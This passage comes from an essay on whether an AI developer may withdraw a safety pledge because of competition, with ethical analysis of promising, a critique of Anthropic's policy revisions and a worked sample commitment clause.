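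Before using such a clause, a developer should run the same tests on the rival's model that it runs on its own model, rather than rely on the rival's publicity. It should ask the rival about its safeguards and have an independent evaluator check the answer. It should then give the cumulative change since a fixed date and explain, for each kind of harm, why total risk wouldn't rise, which it will rarely be able to do for accidents and loss of control. If the rival won't provide the information, the developer should keep its safeguards, because otherwise every developer could use its competitors' secrecy as an excuse.

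Lowering safeguards also carries a legal risk. Williams and colleagues note that a company that once guarded against a danger can hardly claim later that the danger was unforeseeable. They compare AI developers to the operators of five asbestos mines who employed the same worker, where exposure at any two mines would have made him ill. Each operator could argue that its own precautions wouldn't have saved him, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

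### Whether withdrawing a promise wrongs anyone

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes a promise from a statement of intent. Someone who leads others to expect something of him must take reasonable steps to prevent them from losing out by relying on it, and a timely warning may be enough. If he promises, he has deliberately given them an assurance they wanted, and he normally has to keep the promise unless they agree to release him.

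Anthropic's pledge had features of both. It used the word "commit", but it also said that Anthropic would update the policy with its board's approval. A reader in 2023 should have expected changes, but not this one, because Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental and had explicitly refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as an excuse. After October 2024, the exception for competition gave some warning, but Williams and Freund think many people took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

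Employees have the strongest personal complaint. Amodei describes recruiting as the main way responsible practices spread, so some people probably turned down other jobs partly because of the pledge. They can resign, but they can't get back the years they spent there. The company owes them an honest explanation and the freedom to criticise it. Its policy rules out non-disparagement agreements that would stop employees from raising safety concerns.

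Customers have less to complain about, since Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and customers can switch to another supplier. Most investors probably gained, because a pause would have cost them money. Those who invested because of the pledge could fairly object that the company had changed its character, but none of them had bought shares on the stock market, since Anthropic wasn't yet listed in February 2026.

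Regulators may have relied on the pledge on the public's behalf. If a government delays a law because companies have promised to restrain themselves, and a company then withdraws its promise, the public has neither the law nor the promise to protect it. It is hard to show that this happened in Anthropic's case. The company can reply that its first policy helped to inspire laws in California, New York and the EU, but those laws don't replace a promise to pause.

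People near a plant, or at risk from a model, may never have heard of the promise. The firm's duty to them depends on whether the standard was morally required before the promise was made. If it was, the firm must still meet the standard after withdrawing the promise. If it wasn't, the promise created the duty, and fair notice to those who relied on the promise may be enough to end it.

A promise may also lapse when circumstances change in ways nobody foresaw. But Anthropic foresaw competition in 2023 and refused to count it as an excuse, so competition alone is a poor reason to release the company from its promise. Competition would be a much better reason if it meant that keeping the promise endangered the people it was meant to protect, because they would presumably want the company to break it. Anthropic makes that argument, but about a situation that it says hadn't yet arisen. It could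 have kept the pledge and announced what evidence would end it. In its favour, it didn't wait until just before a required pause, when a withdrawal would have left others no time to respond.

### Choices in drafting

A firm can avoid many of these disputes by settling five points in advance.

| Choice | What to write | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A fact that outsiders can check | The firm rewrites the trigger as it gets close |
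| Decision-maker | People whose pay doesn't depend on the answer | They approve every request |
| Outside check | A public finding before the decision | The finding comes too late to matter |
| End condition | A named law or measurable result | The firm stops when it feels satisfied |
| Notice | Enough time for others to act | The change takes effect on the day of the announcement |

Anthropic's policy illustrates several of these problems. The company revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. In the July revision, the company specified that constant or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which is believable. But a company that rewrites a trigger should also publish whether its current models would have met the old one.

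When its policy calls for an outside review, Anthropic gives reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days, so their findings may come after the decision. It hopes reviews will finish earlier. An April update improved this check by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request reviews and approve the reviewers. Whether a commitment ends still often depends on the company's own judgment, as with the January review of its training delay.

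Anthropic weakened its rule on notice. In 2025 it promised to publish changes before they took effect. Version 3.0 allows publication "prior to or on" the effective date, and Anthropic announced that version on the day it took effect, so employees and governments had no period of public notice in which to object.

### A sample clause

One of the three firms, with profits of 100 million a year, could write:

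> From 1 January, we will run our plant only with the safety measure working, whatever our competitors do. We will not withdraw this promise because of lost sales or profits. We may replace the measure only if an inspector chosen by the local authority publishes a finding that, for twelve months, it has increased the total expected harm to outsiders from all three plants. We must then use whichever available measure reduces that total most. Our independent directors must approve the change, and we will give neighbours, staff and the regulator six months' notice and keep the measure in place during that time. This promise ends when the law requires equal or better protection.

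The firm can afford this promise, which holds even if 30% of its sales go to rivals twice as dangerous as it used to be. The measure then prevents only 4.5 million of harm a year, less than it costs, but outsiders as a whole are still safer. The firm can replace the measure only once it has lost more than about 43% of its sales to those rivals, because beyond that point the measure increases total harm. If competitors won't give the inspector the necessary data, the measure stays in place.

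A firm that earns 10 million shouldn't sign this clause. With rivals that dangerous, it might lose enough sales for the measure to increase total harm, and it would then have to look for a replacement. The simpler measure, at 2 million a year, might drive away only 15% of customers instead of 60%, which would reduce total harm by about 1.25 million. But if the rivals were only as dangerous as the firm used to be, the full measure would still reduce total harm, and the firm would have to keep paying for it until its reserves ran out and it closed.

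That firm could promise the simpler measure unconditionally, and promise to install the full one by a fixed date if both rivals signed the same promise. It could also publish its accounts for the measure each year so that outsiders could see when it could afford more.
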